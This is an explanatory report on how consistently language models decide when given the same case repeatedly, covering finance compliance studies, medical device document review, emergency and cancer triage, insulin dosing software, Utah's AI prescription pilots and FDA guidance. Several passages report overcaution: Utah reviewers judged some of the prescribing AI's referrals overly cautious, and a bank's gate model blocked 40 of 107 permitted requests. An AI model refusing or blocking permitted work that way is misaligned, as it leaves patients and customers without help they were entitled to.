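No serving system can guarantee the same answer if the model receives different material. According to OpenAI's *Create a model response*, developers can let a model search the web or a collection of files. If Dana's employer announces redundancies between Monday and Tuesday, a model that searches for the employer's name may read different news on each day. The same interface can return the search results along with the answer, so a bank can store them in Dana's file. An auditor can then rerun the decision with Monday's results.

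Some inputs change without anyone noticing. The standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the model's instructions. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues found that when their tests ran past midnight, the change of date alone could cause up to 37.6% of problems to appear to diverge between GPUs. They had to hold the date constant to measure the hardware's effect.

The date is irrelevant to a mathematics problem, so this is also evidence of poor input robustness, at least in the wording of the answers. Batch-invariant kernels can't fix this because they guarantee the same result only for identical token sequences. A paraphrase can still change the decision.

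Determinism also does not make the answers correct, as Qin and colleagues point out about their own definition. In tests by Xin and colleagues, Qwen3-30B running in SGLang's deterministic mode wrote identical text for each mathematics problem at all three loads. Its accuracy was 93.6%, so it got the same 84 problems wrong each time.

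## Repeated-run experiments on compliance, finance and medical tasks

Xin and colleagues found that a model's wording can change far more often than its final answer, but they used school mathematics problems. Decisions about transaction alerts, regulatory documents and patients leave more room for judgement. In 2025 and 2026, several research teams repeatedly gave models the same alert, document or patient case and counted how often the decision changed.

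### Whether smaller models are more deterministic

Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, tested five models on three financial tasks: answering questions about banks' annual filings, writing client summaries in a fixed format, and turning questions into database queries. Each model did each task 16 times at temperature zero and 16 times at 0.2. At temperature zero, two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Granite 3 8B, gave identical outputs every time. On the questions about filings, Llama 3.3 70B gave identical outputs in 75% of runs and Mistral Medium in 56%. GPT-OSS 120B did so in 12.5% of runs on each of the three tasks. The researchers attributed the variation to the architecture of large models and recommended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for regulated work, including credit decisions.

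None of the tasks was a credit decision, and the study compared exact strings, so a different comma counted as a change. It also didn't separate the effect of model size from that of how each model was served. Qwen ran on a local machine and the other four on IBM's cloud. Granite was perfectly consistent on that cloud, so the cloud alone doesn't explain the pattern, but a provider may run a large model on more GPUs and in different batches than a small one. The estimates are also rough, since GPT-OSS's database queries matched more often at temperature 0.2 (31%) than at zero.

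Other experiments contradict the claim that size itself prevents determinism. Thinking Machines Lab used batch-invariant kernels to get 1,000 identical answers from a model almost twice the size of GPT-OSS 120B. Small models can also vary. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) sent clinical prompts to models of 4 and 8 billion parameters at temperature zero, repeating the same request 20 times in each test. The outputs were always identical when the server handled requests one at a time, but they differed in 4 of 12 tests when the server was also handling other traffic.

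Larger models are sometimes more consistent when researchers compare decisions instead of wording. *Initial-Visit Specialty Triage in Rare Diseases Using Large Language Models* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 629 descriptions of patients with rare diseases, asking which of 30 specialties each patient should see first. Each model ran every case five times at temperature 0.3. On average, 78% of Llama 3.1 8B's runs gave its most common answer for the case, compared with 87% for the 405B version and 97% for Claude Opus 4.5. Two DeepSeek models with 671 billion parameters reached only 89%, so neither larger nor smaller models are reliably more consistent.

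The study at temperature zero probably measured mainly the effects of the serving system, while the study at temperature 0.3 probably measured mostly how strongly each model preferred its usual answer. A bank that picks a small model for its stable text may therefore still get one that often only slightly prefers one answer over another.

### Decisions and tool calls in compliance triage

In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) directly measured whether AI agents made the same decisions across repeated runs. In one task, agents received 50 invented alerts about suspicious transactions and had to dismiss, investigate or escalate each one. They could first check sanctions lists, look up the customer and calculate a risk score. In a second task, they had to fix, quarantine or escalate errors in financial data. The table shows the percentage of cases on which every run agreed.

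| Model | Runs per case | Alerts: decision | Alerts: tool sequence | Data errors: decision | Data errors: tool sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 94 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 8 | 86 | 92 | 84 | 74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 | 68 | 66 | 94 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 82 | 44 | 84 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3 | 72 | 44 | 64 | 20 |

The unanimity rates for eight runs and three runs aren't directly comparable, because each extra run gives a model another chance to give a different decision. A model that gives its usual decision 90% of the time would be unanimous on 73% of cases after three runs but only 43% after eight. GPT-OSS was unanimous on 86% of the alerts over eight runs and Sonnet on 82% over three, but two runs on the same alert disagreed more often for Sonnet. When three runs split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree, so Sonnet's pairwise disagreement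 rate is at least 12%. GPT-OSS's is between 3.5% and 10.5%, depending on how its eight runs split.

Qwen and GPT-OSS both ran locally at temperature zero with the same seed, so this is a fairer comparison of a smaller model with a larger one. But GPT-OSS also writes out its reasoning before it answers, so its runs have more places to diverge.

Two faults in the test software weaken the results. When the software couldn't find a decision in a model's output, it recorded "investigate" for an alert or "quarantine" for a data error, and the saved records don't show when this happened. Some of the agreement may therefore come from these defaults. The requests to Claude also left out the temperature setting, although the logs recorded it as zero.

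Sonnet used the same set of tools on every run of every alert, so its low score for tool sequences reflects only differences in the order and number of lookups, which may be harmless. Some differences between runs on the data errors were more serious. For a record with a negative trade price, Sonnet chose "quarantine" all three times, but it called the tool that refers the problem to a person in only one run.

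In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran a similar test on newer models in July 2026, with three runs on each of 100 cases. On average, 95% of GPT-5.6 Terra's runs on a case gave the most common decision for that case, compared with 94% for Claude Sonnet 5. This measure is more lenient than the one that gave Sonnet 4 a much lower score, because it counts a two-to-one split as 67% agreement instead of as a failure. Sonnet 4 would also have scored about 94% on this measure if all its divided cases had split two to one.

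The new test also recorded what the agents typed into each tool and what came back. On this stricter comparison, agreement fell to 52% for Terra and 45% for Sonnet 5. Some differences were only in wording, such as the reason an agent gave for escalating a case, but others changed the evidence the agent saw. In one case, Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order on all three runs and escalated each time. On one run it searched the history with a different phrase and found nothing, while on the other two it found a record of 50 earlier cases that had ended in escalation. An auditor who saw only the decisions and the tool names would have found no difference between the runs.

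Agreement scores can also be misleading when logs are incomplete. Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call from the record of each of 48 runs that had agreed perfectly. The score stayed at 100% because every record had the same gap. A bank that monitors its agents by agreement score should first compare their logs with the tools' own records.

#### Orders in a simulated hospital

A changed tool call matters most when the call is the action. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested agents that order tests, drugs and referrals in a simulated hospital system with de-identified records of real patients. They ran each of 50 tasks five times. At temperature 0.7, Llama 3.1 8B placed at least one order in 43 tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 tasks, some runs placed an order and others placed none. The clinical content of the orders differed in 28 tasks, including three where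 the dose of a drug changed.

The benchmark's pass-or-fail scoring hid much of this variation. In 22 of the 43 tasks, every run failed, but in different ways. No task passed on every run with orders that differed in substance. The models were small and passed at most 31% of their runs, so the rates are a poor guide to frontier models.

Agents vary less when the software limits what they can do. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that two models had perfect measured reproducibility on two tasks when the software checked each plan against a fixed format before carrying it out. Khatchadourian also found that, on a task requiring the same four lookups in every case, two local models repeated their decisions, lookups and final text exactly over eight runs. A lender could similarly specify which records an agent must check before it decides on a loan.

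### Labels and quoted evidence in device documents

Medical device makers must show that their documents meet each regulatory requirement. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) asked models to prepare a first assessment for an expert to check. Each prompt contained one requirement and public FDA documents, mostly about a single blood glucose meter. The model had to choose "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine", give a reason and quote its evidence.

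Suzuki tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each through two access routes, such as the developer's own API and a cloud reseller. Each of the 14 combinations received the same 70 prompts five times a day on two consecutive days. Ten combinations gave different labels to at least one prompt within a single day, and two more did so only between days. The table shows selected first-day results as the number of prompts, out of 70, on which the five runs differed.

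| Model | Route | Label | Quoted passages | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini API | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude API | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI API | 6 | 11 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude API | 11 | 23 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Azure | 18 | 25 | 70 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Suzuki's own server | 0 | 0 | 0 |

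One requirement called for a study with at least two meters and at least ten measurements per meter at each glucose level. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 quoted a precision study with ten meters and answered "Satisfied". In the next, it quoted a different study in the same document, with two measurements per sample, and answered "Not satisfied". In the other three runs that day, it answered "Cannot determine".

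The passages quoted as evidence often changed even when the label didn't. They differed on as many as 30 of the prompts that got the same label on all five runs, depending on the model and route. A bank's refusal letters could likewise give different reasons for the same decision.

Customers had little control over the variation. Eight of the 14 combinations rejected a temperature of zero, and Google's four accepted the setting but ignored it. Turning reasoning down to its lowest level increased the variation in seven of the eight combinations that allowed it. For GPT-6 Luna on OpenAI's API, the number of prompts with a changed label rose from 14 to 42.

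A test on only one day or through only one route could also have been misleading. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same label in all five runs of every prompt on each day, but its label changed between days on one or two prompts, depending on the route. With the same version and settings, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its quoted passages on 11 prompts through Anthropic's API and on one through Amazon's. Its labels changed on four prompts through Anthropic's API and none through Amazon's, a difference that could be chance.

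#### What made an open-weight model repeatable

Suzuki ran Gemma 4 31B on one GPU with batch-invariant kernels, and the model produced identical text on all 700 runs over two days. The text was also identical when eight senders submitted prompts at once. With the same eight senders but the kernels switched off, the text changed on 58 prompts and the label changed on five. This test took 18% longer with the kernels on.

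Suzuki then tested a full system that read the documents (including scanned pages), searched them for relevant passages and assessed 776 pairs of devices and requirements. The results were identical after interruptions, in a different order and on another machine with the same type of GPU. Moving to a different type of GPU changed 34 of the 776 labels. This was partly because the system read some scanned pages differently and retrieved different passages, but 30 of the changed labels came from identical prompts. Reducing the amount of text the server processed in one step also changed six to eight labels when several requests ran at once, even with the batch-invariant kernels on.

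Suzuki works for the company that built the system, and no one outside the company has repeated the tests. The study didn't measure whether the labels were correct.

### Patients whose triage or treatment changed

In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial models on 50 invented patients in August 2026. They gave each model every case three times, in separate conversations through its ordinary web interface. Two urologists classified every answer as sending the patient to the emergency department, sending them to an outpatient clinic or keeping them at home. The category changed between runs for 6% of patients with GPT-5.6 Sol, 8% with Qwen 3.8-MAX and 22% with Claude Opus 4.8. For the other three models, the figure was between 4% and 16%.

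Most of the changes in advice were between the clinic and home, but a few involved emergencies. Each model answered three times for each of the 25 emergency patients, giving 75 answers. Kimi 3.0 got one wrong, so one patient got the right advice twice and the wrong advice once. An evaluator who ran each case only once would have had a two-in-three chance of missing this error. Claude gave five wrong answers across three patients, and it sent at least two of those patients to the emergency department on some runs but not on others.

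Web search may add to the variation. *ALLMTS* (2026) tested four triage methods with ten runs on each of 50 scenarios. The method that searched the web was the least consistent and changed its category between runs on 13 scenarios.

Treatment advice varied far more. Asoglu, Kose and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Concordance of a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-5)*, used the records of 242 women with gynaecological cancer whose treatment a hospital's specialists had discussed. They asked ChatGPT-5 for a treatment plan for each woman three times in one day, with its default settings. The core recommendation changed for 152 patients, or 63%, most often in drug treatment (51 patients) or surgery (35). Advice stayed the same for 43% of patients with early-stage cancer and 29% of those with advanced cancer.

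Treatment plans can be expected to differ between runs more often than triage categories, because a plan has many parts that can change and a triage category is a single choice. The three plans for each patient were still fairly similar on average, scoring 4.06 on a scale where 5 meant identical. But a difference can still matter to the patient, such as when one plan includes surgery and another does not.

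Doctors also disagree with one another. In *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals* (2026), Roberts had four rheumatologists independently sort 20 invented referrals into five levels of urgency. All four chose the same level for only half of the referrals, and pairs of rheumatologists disagreed on an average of 32%. These results show that some cases have no obvious answer, but they compare different people, as a reproducibility study does. Roberts didn't test the human equivalent of a rerun, in which one rheumatologist would sort the same referral twice without remembering the first time.

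### The results on a common scale

These studies measure consistency in different ways, so their headline figures are hard to compare. The next table converts some of them to disagreement rates. Where a study reports only how many cases were unanimous, or how many runs gave the most common answer, the table shows a range covering every way the divided cases could have split.

| Model | Task | Cases × runs | Disagreement rate | Study |
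|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | Compliance alerts | 50 × 8 | 4–11% | Khatchadourian |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Compliance alerts | 50 × 3 | 12–18% | Khatchadourian |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Compliance alerts | 50 × 3 | 21–32% | Khatchadourian |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Alerts and data errors | 96 × 3 | 7–10% | Khatchadourian |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Alerts and data errors | 94 × 3 | 9–12% | Khatchadourian |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI API) | Device documents | 70 × 5 | 5% | Suzuki |
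| Claude Opus 5.5 (Claude API) | Device documents | 70 × 5 | 8% | Suzuki |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Choice of specialty | 629 × 5 | 4–7% | Song and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Urology triage | 50 × 3 | 4–6% | Cai and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Urology triage | 50 × 3 | 15–22% | Cai and colleagues |
| ChatGPT-5 | Cancer treatment | 242 × 3 | 42–63% | Asoglu and colleagues |

The models from 2026 usually changed about 5% to 12% of their decisions when they ran the same labelling task a second time. A lender's own rate could fall outside this range, because researchers wrote many of the cases themselves and chose how many would be borderline, and that choice largely determines the rate.

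Most of the samples are also small. In the urology study, the category changed for 3 of 50 patients with GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 of 50 with Claude Opus 4.8. The 95% intervals for these shares, 2% to 16% and 13% to 35%, overlap slightly.

The models also go out of date quickly. Cai and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 in August 2026, and by October Suzuki was testing Opus 5.5. A bank can use a published rate to decide what to look for, but it would have to measure the rate again for the model it uses.

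### Whether consistent models are also accurate

Song and colleagues found that more accurate models were generally more consistent. In the urology study, Claude Opus 4.8 scored lowest on both accuracy and consistency, but the most consistent model, Ant Afu, was not the most accurate.

A model can also be both inconsistent and inaccurate. *Benchmarking General Purpose Artificial Intelligence for Accessory Pathway Localisation on 12-Lead Electrocardiograms* describes a test in which ChatGPT 5 Thinking had to locate an abnormal electrical pathway in the heart from each of 49 recordings. It chose the same location on all three runs for only two recordings and was right 19% of the time. A program that always picked the most common location would have been perfectly consistent and right 37% of the time.

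A high consistency score is therefore weak evidence that a particular model is accurate. Claude Opus 4.5 was both the most consistent and the most accurate model in the rare-disease study. It gave its usual answer for the case on 97% of runs, but it was wrong on 29% of runs. Only about 3% of runs departed from the usual answer, so at least seven in eight of its errors were its usual answer. Taking the majority answer over several runs would have corrected very few of them.

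Methods with the same consistency can also differ in accuracy. *ALLMTS* compares two ways of applying a medical guideline. With both, about 97% of runs gave the most common answer for the scenario. The system that carried out the guideline step by step was right on all ten runs for 47 of the 50 scenarios, compared with 43 for a model that read the guideline as a whole.

The clearest counterexample comes from banking. Khatchadourian tested two "gates", models that decide whether a bank's AI assistant may take an action, such as changing a customer's email address. Each gate could allow the action, block it or request a review. Each gate judged the same 108 situations three times. Every situation had a correct answer under explicit rules.

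The first gate, a general language model, gave its most common verdict on 93.1% of runs and was right on 82.6%. The second, a specialised model that picks from a fixed list of verdicts, was more consistent (98.7%) but right on only 54.5%. It blocked 40 of 107 requests that the rules permitted and allowed 36 of 108 that lacked necessary evidence.

A bank might have staff check only the cases on which repeated runs disagree. With the second gate, staff would have checked at most four situations and missed 46 others in which the gate gave the same wrong verdict three times.

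## Insulin dosing and prescription pilots: what the AI is allowed to decide

A developer that can't rely on a language model to make a decision can have the model collect the facts and let a fixed rule decide. UpDoc, a US company, uses this design for insulin dosing. In June 2026 it announced FDA clearance for what it describes as the first medical software with patient-facing language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*. In two Utah pilots, by contrast, AI decides whether to renew a prescription or which acne treatment to prescribe, and physicians check fewer of its decisions as each pilot proceeds.

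### From a spoken reading to an insulin dose

UpDoc's software is for adults with type 2 diabetes, who often have to adjust their insulin every few days until their glucose reaches a target. A clinician first sets each patient's target, doses and adjustment rule, according to the company's summary, which the FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter of 23 December.

Suppose Frank Osei takes 20 units of long-acting insulin a day. His clinician wants his glucose before breakfast to be between 80 and 130 mg/dL. If his last three readings average more than 130, he should add 2 units, and if they average less than 80, he should subtract 2. One report then passes through four steps:

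1. Frank tells the app that this morning's reading was 152.
2. The "Conversation Service" turns his words into a record: fasting glucose, 152 mg/dL, 7:10 a.m.
3. The "Clinical Service" averages this with his last two readings, 144 and 148. The result is 148, so the rule adds 2 units.
4. The app tells Frank to take 22 units.

The software changes the dose by at most 20% at a time, which is 4 units for Frank, unless the clinician sets another limit. He can also report missed doses, meals and symptoms. If he reports a symptom that his treatment plan doesn't cover, the software locks and tells him to seek medical attention.

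The main advantage is that the same record and treatment plan always produce the same dose. A developer could check a rule like Frank's for every combination of average reading and current dose. Frank's clinician can also fully explain the 22 units by pointing to the average and the rule, which a bank can't do for a refusal that depended on how a model sampled its words.

### What the FDA reviewed

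The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc doesn't use the term "language model". Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) points out that the public record also doesn't name a model version or temperature. Innolitics couldn't be sure whether UpDoc's June announcement referred to the December clearance or a newer one. If it meant the December clearance, the device probably uses a language model to gather facts and a "deterministic core" to calculate the dose.

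The FDA cleared the software because it was substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an existing insulin calculator whose users type in their readings. Both products fall under a short regulation written for lung-function calculators. The retinal screening rule requires data on how results vary with the user and the camera, but this regulation has no such requirement.

The FDA's summary lists both "Clinical Studies" and "Non-Clinical Performance" as "Not applicable". The FDA relied on software documentation, including test results, and on usability studies in which patients and clinicians performed critical tasks. Those tests may have covered the conversation, but the summary gives no error rate for it. Innolitics traces the product to a randomised trial of a voice assistant for insulin at Stanford. That trial ended in December 2022, before the release of GPT-4, one of the models UpDoc reportedly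 used in 2024.

The FDA was more specific about future changes. It authorised a predetermined change control plan, which lists changes UpDoc can make without a new application if they pass agreed tests. The list includes new types of insulin and new ways to enter data. Every change must preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic" and pass 100% of the regression tests, which check that existing functions still work. Data imported from another source must match manually entered values exactly.

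A 100% pass rate is a sensible requirement for the dosing rule, but it would be harder to interpret for a conversation that varies between runs. Suppose a test set has 500 spoken phrases and the software gets each one right 99.9% of the time. It would pass the whole set on only 61% of attempts, so the plan would also need to limit retries.

### When the dosing rule gets the wrong facts

If a fixed rule is given a wrong input, it can produce the same wrong dose every time. Suppose Frank's last two readings were 118 and 124, and today's is 115. The average is 119, so his dose should stay at 20 units. If the software transcribes "one fifteen" as "one fifty", the average rises to just over 130 and the dose to 22 units, and rerunning the stored record would give 22 every time.

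The 20% limit keeps a single error like this fairly small, but a missed symptom could be more serious. If Frank mentions that he felt "a bit wobbly" before breakfast, the model might record a possible sign of low glucose on one run and nothing on another. The first run could lower his dose or lock the software, while the second could let the dose rise. Innolitics also considers fact extraction, rather than the model inventing a dose, the main risk in this design.

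A language model that words the final instruction could also introduce an error. The safest design would copy the number of units directly from the dosing rule into the message. Frank can avoid speech errors in his readings by typing them or connecting a glucose meter, but he would still have to report his symptoms.

### Testing the conversation

The glucose reading is the easiest part of the conversation to test because it has a right answer. A developer could record people with different accents, in quiet rooms and noisy kitchens, reading scripts with known values. The developer could then run each recording through the software 20 times and compare the resulting records, ignoring differences in the conversation's wording. The records should include the unit, the time and any symptoms as well as the reading.

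The developer should then feed every record to the dosing rule. Mishearing 152 as 153 will rarely change the dose, but mishearing 115 as 150 may. Replaying the same recording would measure repeatability. Asking the same person to repeat the report would add natural variation in speech, much as taking a new photograph adds variation in retinal screening.

The test would need many different recordings. Even if the software gets 300 independent reports right, its true error rate could be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a patient who reports every morning for 90 days would have a 60% chance of at least one wrong record. After 3,000 correct reports, that chance would be at most about 9%. Running the same 300 recordings ten times would not replace testing 3,000 different ones, because it would add no new voices.

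A confirmation question, such as "I have 150, is that right?", could prevent many errors. If patients caught nine out of ten, the error rate would fall tenfold. But a fixed recording can't answer questions that change between runs, so the developer would also need human testers or simulated patients.

Symptoms are harder to test because clinicians may disagree about whether "a bit wobbly" counts as one. They would have to agree on labels for a set of such phrases before the test. If the software records a phrase as a symptom on only some runs, the cautious solution is to ask a follow-up question or always treat the phrase as a symptom.

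The developer would have to repeat these tests whenever it replaced the language model. The regression tests on the dosing rule would still pass, because the rule would not have changed. UpDoc's list of authorised changes doesn't mention replacing a language model. The company says it will assess any change outside the list to decide whether the change needs a new FDA submission. Some model providers retire a version little more than a year after releasing it, so UpDoc may have to make that decision soon.

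### Two prescription pilots in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend specific state rules so that a company can test an AI service. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, contains the terms of the first prescription pilot. Since January 2026, Doctronic's AI has handled requests to renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. It checks the patient's identity, a photograph of the old label and pharmacy records, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and symptoms.

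The system can approve the renewal or refer the patient to a physician, but it can't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It still has more discretion than UpDoc's dosing rule allows, because no clinician has decided in advance which answers from this patient justify a renewal. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) counts 192 permitted drugs, including vitamins and the blood thinner apixaban. Renewing apixaban could be dangerous for a patient who has started to bleed, while delaying a renewal could leave another patient unprotected against a stroke.

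A second company, Nolla Health, has an AI that issues initial prescriptions for acne, Becker's Hospital Review reported on 5 October 2026 (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the AI treats only adults without severe acne and prescribes only creams and other topical drugs. It chooses from preapproved treatments based on photographs of the face and structured clinical data.

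Both pilots reduce physician review in three stages.

| Physician review | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Every decision, before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Every decision, afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | 500 patients, with daily reviews |
| A sample, afterwards | 5–10% of renewals each month | A weekly sample |

The federal position is less clear. A law professor interviewed by ASCO AI in Oncology asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review, because a state can't waive federal law. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers Nolla, stresses that it is not an endorsement. Nolla's terms of service may not exclude its liability for harm caused by the AI's outputs.

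### What agreement with physicians measures

Utah has published results from the first five months of Doctronic's pilot. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a lab result. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and the rest overly cautious. These figures imply that physicians agreed with about 85% of the AI's decisions overall.

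Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of two physicians supported the renewal in 97% of the cases where the AI recommended it. But the second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had asked for more information, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. A second review of the other 91% would probably have produced some new objections. The second physician sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputed cases, which suggests that physicians differ considerably on the difficult ones.

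None of these figures measures repeatability, because each compares one AI decision with a physician's judgement. As with a bank's approval rate, the same 85% could come from a system that always makes the same decision on the same case or from one whose runs disagree about 26% of the time.

Nolla's figure could be consistent with even more variation between runs. The company told ASCO AI in Oncology that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its treatment recommendations. If clinicians would accept either of two creams and the system picked one at random, they would agree with it every time, but two runs would give different creams half the time. In general, the probability that two runs differ is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities of the options. A system that chooses among three treatments with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 would give different ones in 46% of pairs of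 runs. This may not matter if all three suit the patient equally well, but someone would have to show that they do.

Doctronic's agreement requires the company to log every decision point and report how often physicians agree with approvals and denials. It doesn't require the company to process any request twice, and it sets no minimum agreement rate for moving to the next stage. Doctronic's application cited a study of 500 urgent-care cases, co-written by its founders, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. That study also measured agreement with clinicians, not repeatability, and it tested a different task from the pilot's. Nolla's agreement allows outside auditors to use patient data without names for "statistical validation", which could include repeated runs.

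### The case for staged review and its limits

Staged review has an advantage over repeated runs because a physician can spot an error that the AI makes every time. In the first stage, the physician can also stop a bad prescription before it reaches the pharmacy. In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and asked for the pilot to be suspended. Officials refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) because a physician was still reviewing every refill.

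Utah knew of no serious safety incidents caused by the pilot after about three months, according to the state Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in its disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate" at most. This is encouraging, but the American College of Physicians objects that agreement rates alone don't show that the tool is safe for independent use. Physicians may also be inclined to accept the AI's recommendation if they see it before they decide. The pilot could reduce this problem by having some of them judge the case before seeing the recommendation.

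Review protects patients much less once reviewers check only a sample of renewals. Suppose Doctronic's AI eventually handles 2,000 renewals a month and makes a dangerous error in one out of 500, an average of four a month. A 5% sample would have an 18% chance of including at least one of those errors, and a 10% sample a 33% chance. By the time a reviewer found one, the patient might have been taking the drug for weeks.

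The early results also apply only to the system that physicians reviewed. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals after physicians judged some referrals too cautious. That might help patients, but it would change how the AI handles the cases where its judgement is least certain. The agreement doesn't require Doctronic to restart the review after such a change. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar quoted in TechTarget, warns more generally that vendors may make significant changes with less scrutiny than the original product received.

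Utah could add repeatability evidence without enrolling new patients. Doctronic could take the stored answers from the first 250 patients and run each case ten more times, for a total of 2,500 runs. If most of the variation was in cases that physicians had also disputed, the system could refer any patient whose runs gave different results. If the variation also affected renewals that every physician had approved, the state would have a reason to delay the next stage. Doctronic could repeat the test after each update, before the new version made any decisions about patients.

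## The FDA's 2026 discussion paper and the EU AI Act: testing systems whose answers vary

Neither of Utah's prescription agreements requires a company to run the same case twice. The FDA raised the possibility of such a test in a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, released on 18 August 2026. The European Union's AI Act goes further and requires high-risk systems to perform "consistently", but it doesn't specify whether this applies to each answer or only to overall performance.

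The FDA has committed to very little so far. On the page accompanying the paper, FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency says that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't set out the evidence the FDA will expect from manufacturers. It also leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the aim is to inform future guidance, which could take years. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, with the main guidance following years later. In the meantime, policy developed through decisions on individual products, and this may happen again with clearances like UpDoc's.

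### Why a fixed answer key doesn't work

A retinal screening device receives a photograph and returns one of a few results, so a manufacturer can compare each result with an expert's. A chatbot that advises people with chest pain can receive almost any message and reply well in many ways, so a test that accepted only one stored reply would reject most good replies.

In a passage that Digital Health Insights quotes, the FDA also accepts that it "may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input". In its questions for a 2024 advisory committee, the FDA noted that generative products can even be "intended to provide variable outputs for the same inputs".

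According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024), the committee recommended that manufacturers characterise repeatability and reproducibility before a device reaches the market. It acknowledged that this may be difficult when the device relies on another company's foundation model. It also suggested that users may need to know that an output might not be reproducible. A patient who knew this could ask the same question again, but she would have to decide which answer to follow if the answers differed.

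### Two risk axes

The FDA's paper sorts the functions of a device by what they do and by how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. A function may give general information, direct the user towards an action, act under a clinician's supervision or act alone. The fullest public account of the paper is *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that sells regulatory services to device makers.

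Advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low, while advice on whether chest pain warrants a trip to the emergency department ranks high, even though the software takes no action itself. Among autonomous functions, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Directive advice is still directive if the software adds "talk to your doctor."

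The first axis closely resembles the scale of decision authority, but it gives each function a single position, and a language model's position may change from run to run. The model could list common causes of chest pain on one run and tell the same patient to call an ambulance on the next. The FDA would assess whole conversations, because a chat that begins with information can shift to directing action. A manufacturer would need to repeat those conversations to find out how often that happens.

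The FDA also suggests that functions for patients may rank higher than those for clinicians, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) opposes any such presumption. It argues that a tool whose output a patient will discuss at a later appointment is less risky than one that recommends an immediate change of medication. That is reasonable, but the later appointment protects the patient only if she attends it, and the tool's output could lead her to cancel.

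### An examination for devices

The FDA's proposed assessment borrows from how doctors qualify. A medical school can't test a student on every patient she will meet, so it examines her knowledge, watches her practise and relies on later checks. For a device, the first stage would be benchmarking, a large set of tests without patients. The second would be clinical confirmation, which could mean running the device on old patient records, comparing its output with clinicians' judgements or conducting a prospective study. The manufacturer would have to test the finished device in the configuration it plans to sell, not just the underlying model.

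The analogy with a licensing examination has a weakness on repeatability. An examination gives an average over many questions, and a device can get the same average twice while changing many of its answers. Examiners need to ask a language model the same question twenty times in an hour, which they seldom need to do with a doctor.

Shadow deployment is a form of clinical confirmation that suits repeated runs particularly well. The device processes real cases, but clinicians don't see its output. A manufacturer could run each case five times and measure the disagreement rate on ordinary patients without exposing any of them to a conflicting answer.

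#### The element on robustness, reliability and reproducibility

Benchmarking would cover up to ten elements, depending on the device. Innolitics lists four things that the FDA wants examined under "robustness, reliability, reproducibility": repeated runs, paraphrases, the order of the input and long conversations. For the chest pain chatbot, a manufacturer might test them like this:

| Test | What changes | What should stay the same |
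|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Nothing | The advice to seek emergency care |
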